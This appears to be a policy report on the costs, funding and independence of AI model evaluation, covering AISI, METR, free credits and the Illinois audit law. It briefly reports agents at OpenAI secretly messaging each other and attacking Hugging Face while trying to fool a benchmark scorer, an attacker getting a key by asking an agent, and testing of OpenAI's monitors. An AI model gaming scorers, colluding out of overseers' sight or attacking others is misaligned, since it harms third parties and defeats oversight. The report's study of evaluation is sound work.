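| One cheap benchmark | WebArena-Pro with GPT 6.1 Sol, one trial | $166 |
| One expensive benchmark | PaperBench, one trial | about $9,500 |
| A sweep | HAL, nine models on nine benchmarks, one trial | $40,000 |
| Repeated trials | The same sweep with eight trials | $320,000 |
| Continuous testing | 12 new models a year | about $600,000 a year |

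### Government institutes and nonprofits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could pay for all of this from a small part of its budget. The science department's spending plan, DSIT (2025), gives it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough "to maintain current operations". In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If AISI spread the new money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would have £100 million in each of them.

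At the same exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million, so continuous testing would take less than 1% of the budget. The AI Security Institute also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which could cover the GPU time that some benchmarks need.

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, is smaller but growing quickly. Its entry in Impala's nonprofit database, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, lists an operating budget of about $8.2 million in 2025. Continuous testing would have taken about 7% of that budget. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This is more than eight times the 2025 budget, though donors may pay it over several years.

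Nearly all of METR's money comes from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses free tokens from them, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

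Judging by what they have run, Epoch AI and ARC Prize can pay for expensive tests of a few models. Epoch AI's research-automation experiment would have cost up to $15,000 in GPU time at $2.50 an hour, and ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard accepts systems that cost up to $10,000 to run. These figures don't show whether either organisation could test every new model with repeated trials.

### Companies that build or rank models

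AI companies can afford continuous testing. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million, so even the $320,000 version of HAL would add less than 1% to that cost. A company can probably run its own models for less than the list price.

Developers have to test much more often than outsiders because they need to know how a model changes during training. Hugging Face gives the example of Pythia, a family of 16 research models with 154 saved versions of each. Running a standard set of language-model tests on all the versions may cost more than training the models did, and agent benchmarks cost more than those tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 cost $287 with Claude Opus 4.8. At that price, testing 154 versions of one model would cost about $44,000.

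Commercial benchmarkers test many released models but may not run each one many times. Vals AI's single-trial results for 26 models on its index of AI research tasks cost less than $105,000 in total, apparently excluding GPU time. A hypothetical 1,000-task index would cost roughly $3,000 to $8,000 per model at the per-task costs Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Even with modest revenue, a company that sells benchmark results could afford that for every major release.

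### Universities, public grants and individuals

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) is a good example of what a well-supported university group can do. It had money from two foundations, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and from three Princeton programmes, as well as API credits from OpenAI and Google. Even so, the team could afford only one run of most combinations.

Public research grants could cover a sweep, but they usually have to pay for staff as well. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. That is about $268,000, which would not cover eight trials of HAL even if none of it went to salaries.

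AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. It has over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that it supports 60 projects in eight countries. An even split would give each project about £450,000 (roughly $600,000). That would pay for one year of continuous testing, but the projects are for alignment research, so only part of the money is likely to go on running agents.

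A university with free hours on a national supercomputer could avoid the $4,740 in GPU rental for testing one model on Infrathon, and could run open-weight models itself. But it would still have to pay API fees to test most Claude or GPT models, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release their weights. Free GPU time would have saved little of the $40,000 spent on HAL, which was almost entirely for tokens.

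Individuals can afford small experiments with cheap models. Smékal's 2,700 rollouts with Kimi K3 probably cost between $300 and $1,500, based on typical costs at low and maximum effort. Individuals can also do useful work without running any agents. Ndzomga used HAL's public results to find out how many tasks a cheaper benchmark needs.

Free software reduces the set-up work too. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework. Inspect could save a small group some of the engineering that HAL's team had to do, but the group would still have to pay for tokens.

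| Type of organisation | Example | Documented money or spending | What it could run at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Developer of a frontier model | $50 million to $100 million to train one model | Continuous testing, with repeated trials |
| Government institute | AISI | £60 million a year, with another £120 million announced | Continuous testing, if companies share their models |
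| Well-funded nonprofit | METR | $8.2 million budget in 2025, then $71 million in commitments | Continuous testing, if companies share their models |
| Commercial benchmarker | Vals AI | Up to $4,011 per model on one index | Single trials of each major release |
| University group | HAL | $40,000 for one sweep | An occasional sweep, or repeated trials on a few benchmarks |
| Individual | Smékal | Probably $300 to $1,500 for one study | One cheap benchmark, or repeated trials on a few tasks |

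### The argument about accountability

The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the Every Eval Ever database, argues in its article on Hugging Face that these costs have become a barrier to accountability. It says academic groups, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability. It also argues that running a benchmark once is too limited a test. If only AI companies can afford reliable results, they will be the main evaluators of the systems they build, unless someone subsidises outsiders.

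The argument is strongest for comparisons of several models on long tasks. Running six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI created the cheaper Code-Dev version because many groups couldn't afford the full benchmark. Code-Dev doesn't run the agent's code, which lowers the cost of one evaluation from about $9,500 to $4,200. A stronger judge would raise the cost of the full benchmark. With OpenAI's o1, grading alone would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20.

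Agent benchmarks are also harder to shrink than older tests of language models. Researchers cut the computation for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. At a hundredth of the price, its most expensive evaluation would have cost $109 instead of $10,926. Ndzomga's method for agents cuts the cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, which would still leave PaperBench at $2,700 or more. Hugging Face lists no general method for cutting the cost of benchmarks that involve training models.

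The claim about government institutes doesn't fit AISI. One PaperBench evaluation would cost about 0.01% of its annual budget, and eight trials of HAL would cost 0.4%. The claim may be truer in other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten others with similar institutes, and some of those institutes may have much less money.

### Cheap runs and falling prices

Every individual run in Hugging Face's cost ranges for seven of HAL's benchmarks cost less than $3,000, so the argument about affordability is weaker for ordinary benchmarks. The article's example of a run that costs more than a graduate student's annual travel budget is the most expensive GAIA run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the same benchmark for $178.

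Even comparisons with repeated trials can be cheap. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 entries for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $1,500 in total, apparently with five trials per task. A university group or a newspaper could afford to check companies' claims about released models this way on fairly short tasks.

Claims about long scientific tasks would be much harder to check. Running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, with three trials per task, cost $25,400 in total. Claims that an AI system can do weeks of research are among the most expensive to check and probably among the most important.

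Falling prices help outsiders less than they seem to, because the saving comes from switching to a newer, cheaper model. Testing that model doesn't show whether the company's claims about the original model were true.

### Staff and access to unreleased models

Staff time can cost more than tokens. The HAL paper has 31 authors. If each spent one month on it at a hypothetical cost of $5,000, their time would have cost $155,000, almost four times the token bill. Work inside AI companies may need few tokens but a lot of skilled labour. For example, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. At a hypothetical $200,000 a year each, their time would have cost about $23,000.

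Organisations outside industry also struggle to hire people with the right skills. Hugging Face cites a 2023 study by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which found that about 70% of AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. AISI has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri call them its "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. Funding is part of the problem, since an institute that could match private salaries would find it easier to hire.

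A larger budget does little to help an evaluator get a model that its developer won't share. AISI has no legal power to make companies provide models before release. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

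Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The US government then reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI regained access after 17 days, but the episode showed that a government institute with £60 million a year can lose its most important work because of a decision in another country.

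METR also depends on companies' cooperation. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Evaluators can't buy this access at list price. METR's list of updates from June to early November 2026 includes two pre-deployment evaluations, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but none of GPT-6 Astra. METR has $71 million in new commitments, so the cost of tokens probably doesn't explain Astra's absence.

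Access to unreleased models also brings security costs. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A company would reasonably expect stronger protection for an unreleased model, which a university group or an individual would find harder to provide.

Money is the main obstacle for small groups that want to test released models thoroughly, as the EvalEval Coalition argues, and more grants would help them. The best-funded evaluators are limited more by access to models, so they need dependable agreements with companies or a legal right to test their models.

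### Who pays for audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. The rule covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

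The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, explains that payment for the audit is the only financial tie allowed between them. The payment can't depend on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to approve everything, but an auditor may still hope the company will rehire it the next year.

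Running agents is unlikely to be a serious financial burden for these companies. Even the $600,000 programme of continuous testing would be about 0.1% of $500 million in revenue. But an audit may involve little or no benchmarking. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers compliance with the law's provisions on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they handle catastrophic risks.

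An auditor could check much of this from company records. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer must also publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An auditor that repeated the company's agent tests would presumably include the cost in its fee.

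Finding qualified auditors may be harder than paying them. Skadden notes that an auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, which relatively few organisations have. METR is one of them, but it has never accepted funding from AI companies and would have to start doing so to work as a paid auditor.

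## How free credits and sponsored access shape independent evaluation

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" in its evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it tokens and model access. In 2026, thieves used about $600,000 of METR's free credits, and an investigation of a hacking incident at OpenAI used about $400,000 more. Each sum is at least ten times the token bill for the original Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL).

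### What companies provide

API credits are the most common form of support, but they pay only for the provider's own models, so they rarely cover a whole evaluation. For a clean-start run of CUA-Recovery with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic credits would cover the agent's $260, but the evaluator would still need $120 in cash or OpenAI credits for the judge. Cloud credits cover sandboxes and GPUs, as when CoreWeave supplied the computing power for Vals AI's index.

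How much evaluation a grant covers depends on the benchmark. For example, $5,000 in OpenAI credits would pay for 30 runs of WebArena-Pro with GPT 6.1 Sol, but only about half of one PaperBench evaluation. Before relying on a grant, an evaluator should find out when the credits expire, which models they cover and whether the company wants to see the results before publication.

A higher rate limit can matter as much as money. Providers cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute, and long agent tasks easily reach these caps. GPT-5.6 Sol used 8.4 billion tokens on Terminal-Bench-Science. If every token counted towards the limit, the evaluation would take almost six days at one million tokens per minute, or 14 hours at ten million. An evaluator with only a few days to test a model before its release may therefore need a higher limit even if the tokens are free.

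Some access has no list price. In a post about its security, METR (2026) distinguishes keys for public models from more sensitive keys, which give access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, or reasoning that ordinary customers can't see. Such access can affect what a test measures. For example, a model with safeguards may refuse a hacking task it could have completed, and a model's hidden reasoning may include an acknowledgment that it was cheating.

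Evaluators get the closest access when they work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace.

Companies can also pay evaluators directly, as Illinois will require large developers to do for their audits.

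### The stolen key

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account for public models. A fault in the server's login page silently switched off authentication, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got the key by asking one of the agents for it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the model's developer had given METR.

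That is about $29,000 a day, or about $200,000 a week. Two days would have cost more than all of HAL's original rollouts. METR's entire operating budget averaged about $158,000 a week in 2025.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff were used to evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens and produce rate-limit errors, many of which don't reflect heavy use. The internal usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit a limit. METR wasn't paying, so there was "no natural token spend ceiling", and there was no way at the time to set a limit on that kind of key.

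A paying customer would probably have found out sooner, from an invoice or a declined card, but would then have had to deal with the bill. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* points out that other organisations might not be so lucky. A bill of that size would be ruinous for most university groups.

METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can. Any evaluator with free credits needs something similar, because theft or an agent stuck in a loop can use up credits without creating a charge that anyone would notice. The simplest protection is to treat the credits as cash, with a budget for each experiment at list price and a daily alert set a little above the highest legitimate use. Recording the list-price value also lets readers without credits work out what the same test would cost them.

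### The $400,000 investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through known weaknesses. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the benchmark's scorer.

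*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises, where the company let the three outside researchers examine what had happened. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI also gave them unusually high rate limits so they could get through the material quickly.

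The researchers needed so many tokens because they had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents to analyze, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. One person reading a record each working day would take about five years to finish the records. The researchers instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The bill comes to about $300 per record, although some of the money went on other experiments. Outsiders cannot check the total against token counts because OpenAI redacted some of the figures on the size of the data.

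Staff time cost much less than the tokens. The report came out four weeks after the first visit. Three people working full time for that period would have cost about $46,000 at a hypothetical $200,000 a year each, about a ninth of the token bill. By contrast, people probably did most of the work when METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring systems. Someone who budgets for an incident investigation as if it were an ordinary research project could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

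The credits also influenced the method. OpenAI credits normally buy only OpenAI models, so the company under investigation probably supplied the models that read the evidence. Wijk and colleagues list their heavy reliance on "often-unreliable AI agents" as a limitation. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) also reports that they warned this reliance could weaken the investigation. A model from another developer might make different mistakes, so having one reread a sample would be a useful check. OpenAI would have to let the investigators send the records to a competitor's model or to one they run themselves.

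The investigation would not have happened without OpenAI's help. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice, once to answer their questions about how it had compiled the data and once to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps. But OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered, and the scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

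### What free tokens do to a comparison

Credits can distort a comparison between companies even if nobody wants a particular result. Suppose an evaluator has $4,000 in cash and $20,000 in credits from company A, and each run of company A's or company B's agent costs $2,000. The evaluator can run A's agent ten times with the credits but B's only twice with the cash.

The extra runs make A's average more precise without biasing it, and they let the evaluator measure whether A's agent succeeds on all ten trials. The comparison becomes biased when the evaluator uses the spare runs to improve the scaffold. Each free run of A's agent can reveal a badly described tool or a time limit that is too short, and the fixes will suit A's model best. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should give both agents the same number of trials and the same amount of development, even if that leaves most of the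 credits unspent.

Free credits may have had a mild effect on which models HAL tested. Its credits came from OpenAI and Google, and it left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web to save money. Opus 4.1 was also the most expensive model in the study, so the team might have left it out anyway. With enough Anthropic credits, though, cost would not have been a reason to exclude it.

The model an evaluator tests may also differ from the one customers use. A sponsored key identifies its owner, and METR mentions that some models come with special settings enabled for METR. Such settings are often necessary, but the results may not apply to the public version. For a released model, an evaluator can check by repeating part of the test through an ordinary paid account. At HAL's average of $1.84 per rollout, 500 rollouts would cost $920. A sample of that size would reveal only a large difference,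 but the check is worth the price for a result that used hundreds of thousands of dollars in credits.

### Who gets access

Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise in assessing frontier models, including knowledge of how evaluations can go wrong. It also says an evaluator must be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

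These criteria are sensible, but free tokens fit the second one awkwardly. An evaluator that can't run its tests without a company's credits depends on that company operationally, even if it receives no money from it. METR is better placed than most because it has $71 million in new commitments and could buy tokens for public models. A small group with no other funding would find it much harder to meet Anthropic's standard while using Anthropic's credits.

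The company also applies the criteria itself. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can keep that pledge and still choose which evaluators to invite.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is the wrong choice to check Anthropic because it is too close to the company. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standard that applies to accountants. In the summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. This rule is weaker than the one for accountants, which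 removes the person with the conflict.

The stricter rule is difficult to apply in practice because few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked or studied with people at the companies. Excluding all of them could leave independent evaluators who miss the important problems. This is a reason to use several evaluators with different backgrounds, so that the result doesn't depend on one organisation's personal ties to the companies.

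Voluntary access also means the most open companies receive the most scrutiny. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and no reviews of risk reports by Google or Meta. A reader who counted published criticisms would conclude that Anthropic had the most problems, but it may only have shown METR the most documents.

### What evaluators may publish

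The terms of METR's recent work differ from one project to the next.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | The company's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Hacking incident at OpenAI | About 1,300 agent records and 70,000 messages and files | Redact any non-public information | OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts of agents' reasoning |
| 20 October | Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
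| 5 November | Automated research section of the same report | The private report and extensive other data | Redact any non-public information | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| 5 November | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The October review had the worst formal terms, because Anthropic could have stopped publication, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions. After its feedback, the reviewers edited wording, clarified points and made an improvement in method, but changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and they expect different terms in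 future.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions under the new arrangement without a veto from Anthropic. The first large assessment to follow, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

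The November team had much more to redact because it had seen a large amount of private data, while the October reviewers had read one document. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom. It is more useful to ask whether the evaluator may disclose that something is missing and say whether the conclusions depend on it. METR had that right in November and used it to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

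Readers still have to take the conclusions partly on trust. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outside experts would most want to debate this kind of evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, had warned about this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for an evaluator's verdict to replace public evidence. Evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An accountant can certify private books because other accountants would mostly agree on what the books should contain, whereas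 two AI evaluators with the same private data might not agree at all.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Public benchmarks have an advantage in repeatability. Anyone with a few hundred dollars can repeat a run of Terminal-Bench 2.1 on a released model, but repeating an assessment based on a company's internal records requires the company's permission.

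### Whether support softens the findings

METR has criticised its sponsors several times. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR would have had little reason to publish either finding if it only wanted to protect its supply of tokens.

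The best evidence that relationships with companies can influence evaluators also comes from METR's own work. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they were conscious a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI's feedback also led them to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

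The motive they describe is public-spirited, since more investigations would be good for everyone, but it has the same effect as self-interest. Evaluators will be tempted to choose milder words whether they want to keep companies cooperative or keep their own credits. No conflict-of-interest policy can remove this pressure while access is voluntary.

On this evidence, support seems to affect tone and detail more than the main conclusions. However, the evidence includes only work that companies agreed to and METR published. There are no reports to examine from investigations that companies refused or from critics who were never invited.

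Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges's strongest argument against this comparison is that after a serious disagreement, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The October terms protect METR's right to publish, but that right is worth less if Anthropic can end the access METR needs to produce findings. Voluntary access can stop quickly even for a government body, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it went 17 days without new models.

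Ending the METR team's access after such a public announcement would attract attention and look like an admission. Smaller changes would be harder to see. A company could lower a rate limit, let a grant of credits expire or take longer to answer questions, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the change was deliberate or due to an ordinary shortage of capacity.

### Other ways to pay

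Evaluators could buy their own tokens. The $400,000 investigation would have taken about 0.6% of METR's new commitments. Paying would remove the most visible tie to the companies and restore a natural limit on spending. But if METR spent $1 million a year on tokens it could have had for free, it would give up about five researchers at $200,000 each. Since the companies would still control access to unreleased models, METR may gain more independence by hiring those researchers than by paying for its tokens.

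Groups that test only released models don't need a company's permission, so money would make them almost fully independent. Donors could help them most through a pooled fund that pays for tokens from any provider. METR already receives general support from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which separate it from any single donor. A fund reserved for model use could do the same for university groups.

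Developers could also put credits into a shared pool and let an independent body distribute them. If five developers each contributed $2 million in credits a year, each share would cover five investigations as large as the one at OpenAI, or several hundred runs of an ordinary benchmark. The credits would probably cost each developer less than $2 million, because list prices include a profit margin. A developer that disliked one evaluator's findings would have to withdraw from the whole pool to stop supporting that evaluator, which would be much more public than not renewing a single grant.

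Public compute can't run a closed model, but investigators could use it to run an open-weight model that analyses agent records, which would reduce their dependence on company models. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $400,000 buys 160,000 hours, or about 240 H100s running for four weeks. A national computing programme could provide that, though a company might refuse to let its records be sent outside its own systems.

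| Source of support | Works for closed models | Works before release | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits from the tested company | Yes | If the company agrees | The company |
| Pooled fund that buys tokens | Yes | No | The donors |
| Shared pool of donated credits | Yes | If the companies agree | Any company, for its own models |
| Public compute | No | No | The government |
| Legal right of access | Yes | If the law covers it | Lawmakers or a court |

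Only a legal right of access would stop a company from choosing or dismissing its evaluators. The Illinois audit rule is only a partial solution, because developers will still pick the auditors. A stronger law could let a public body choose the auditors and protect their right to disclose what a company has redacted.

Such a law would also have to cover tokens and rate limits, because a right to test a model is worth little if the evaluator can't afford the test or if the rate limit stretches a two-day job over a month. The simplest rule would require the developer to supply the computing power for any test within an agreed budget. An investigation on the scale of OpenAI's would cost even the smallest company covered by the Illinois rule less than 0.1% of a year's revenue.
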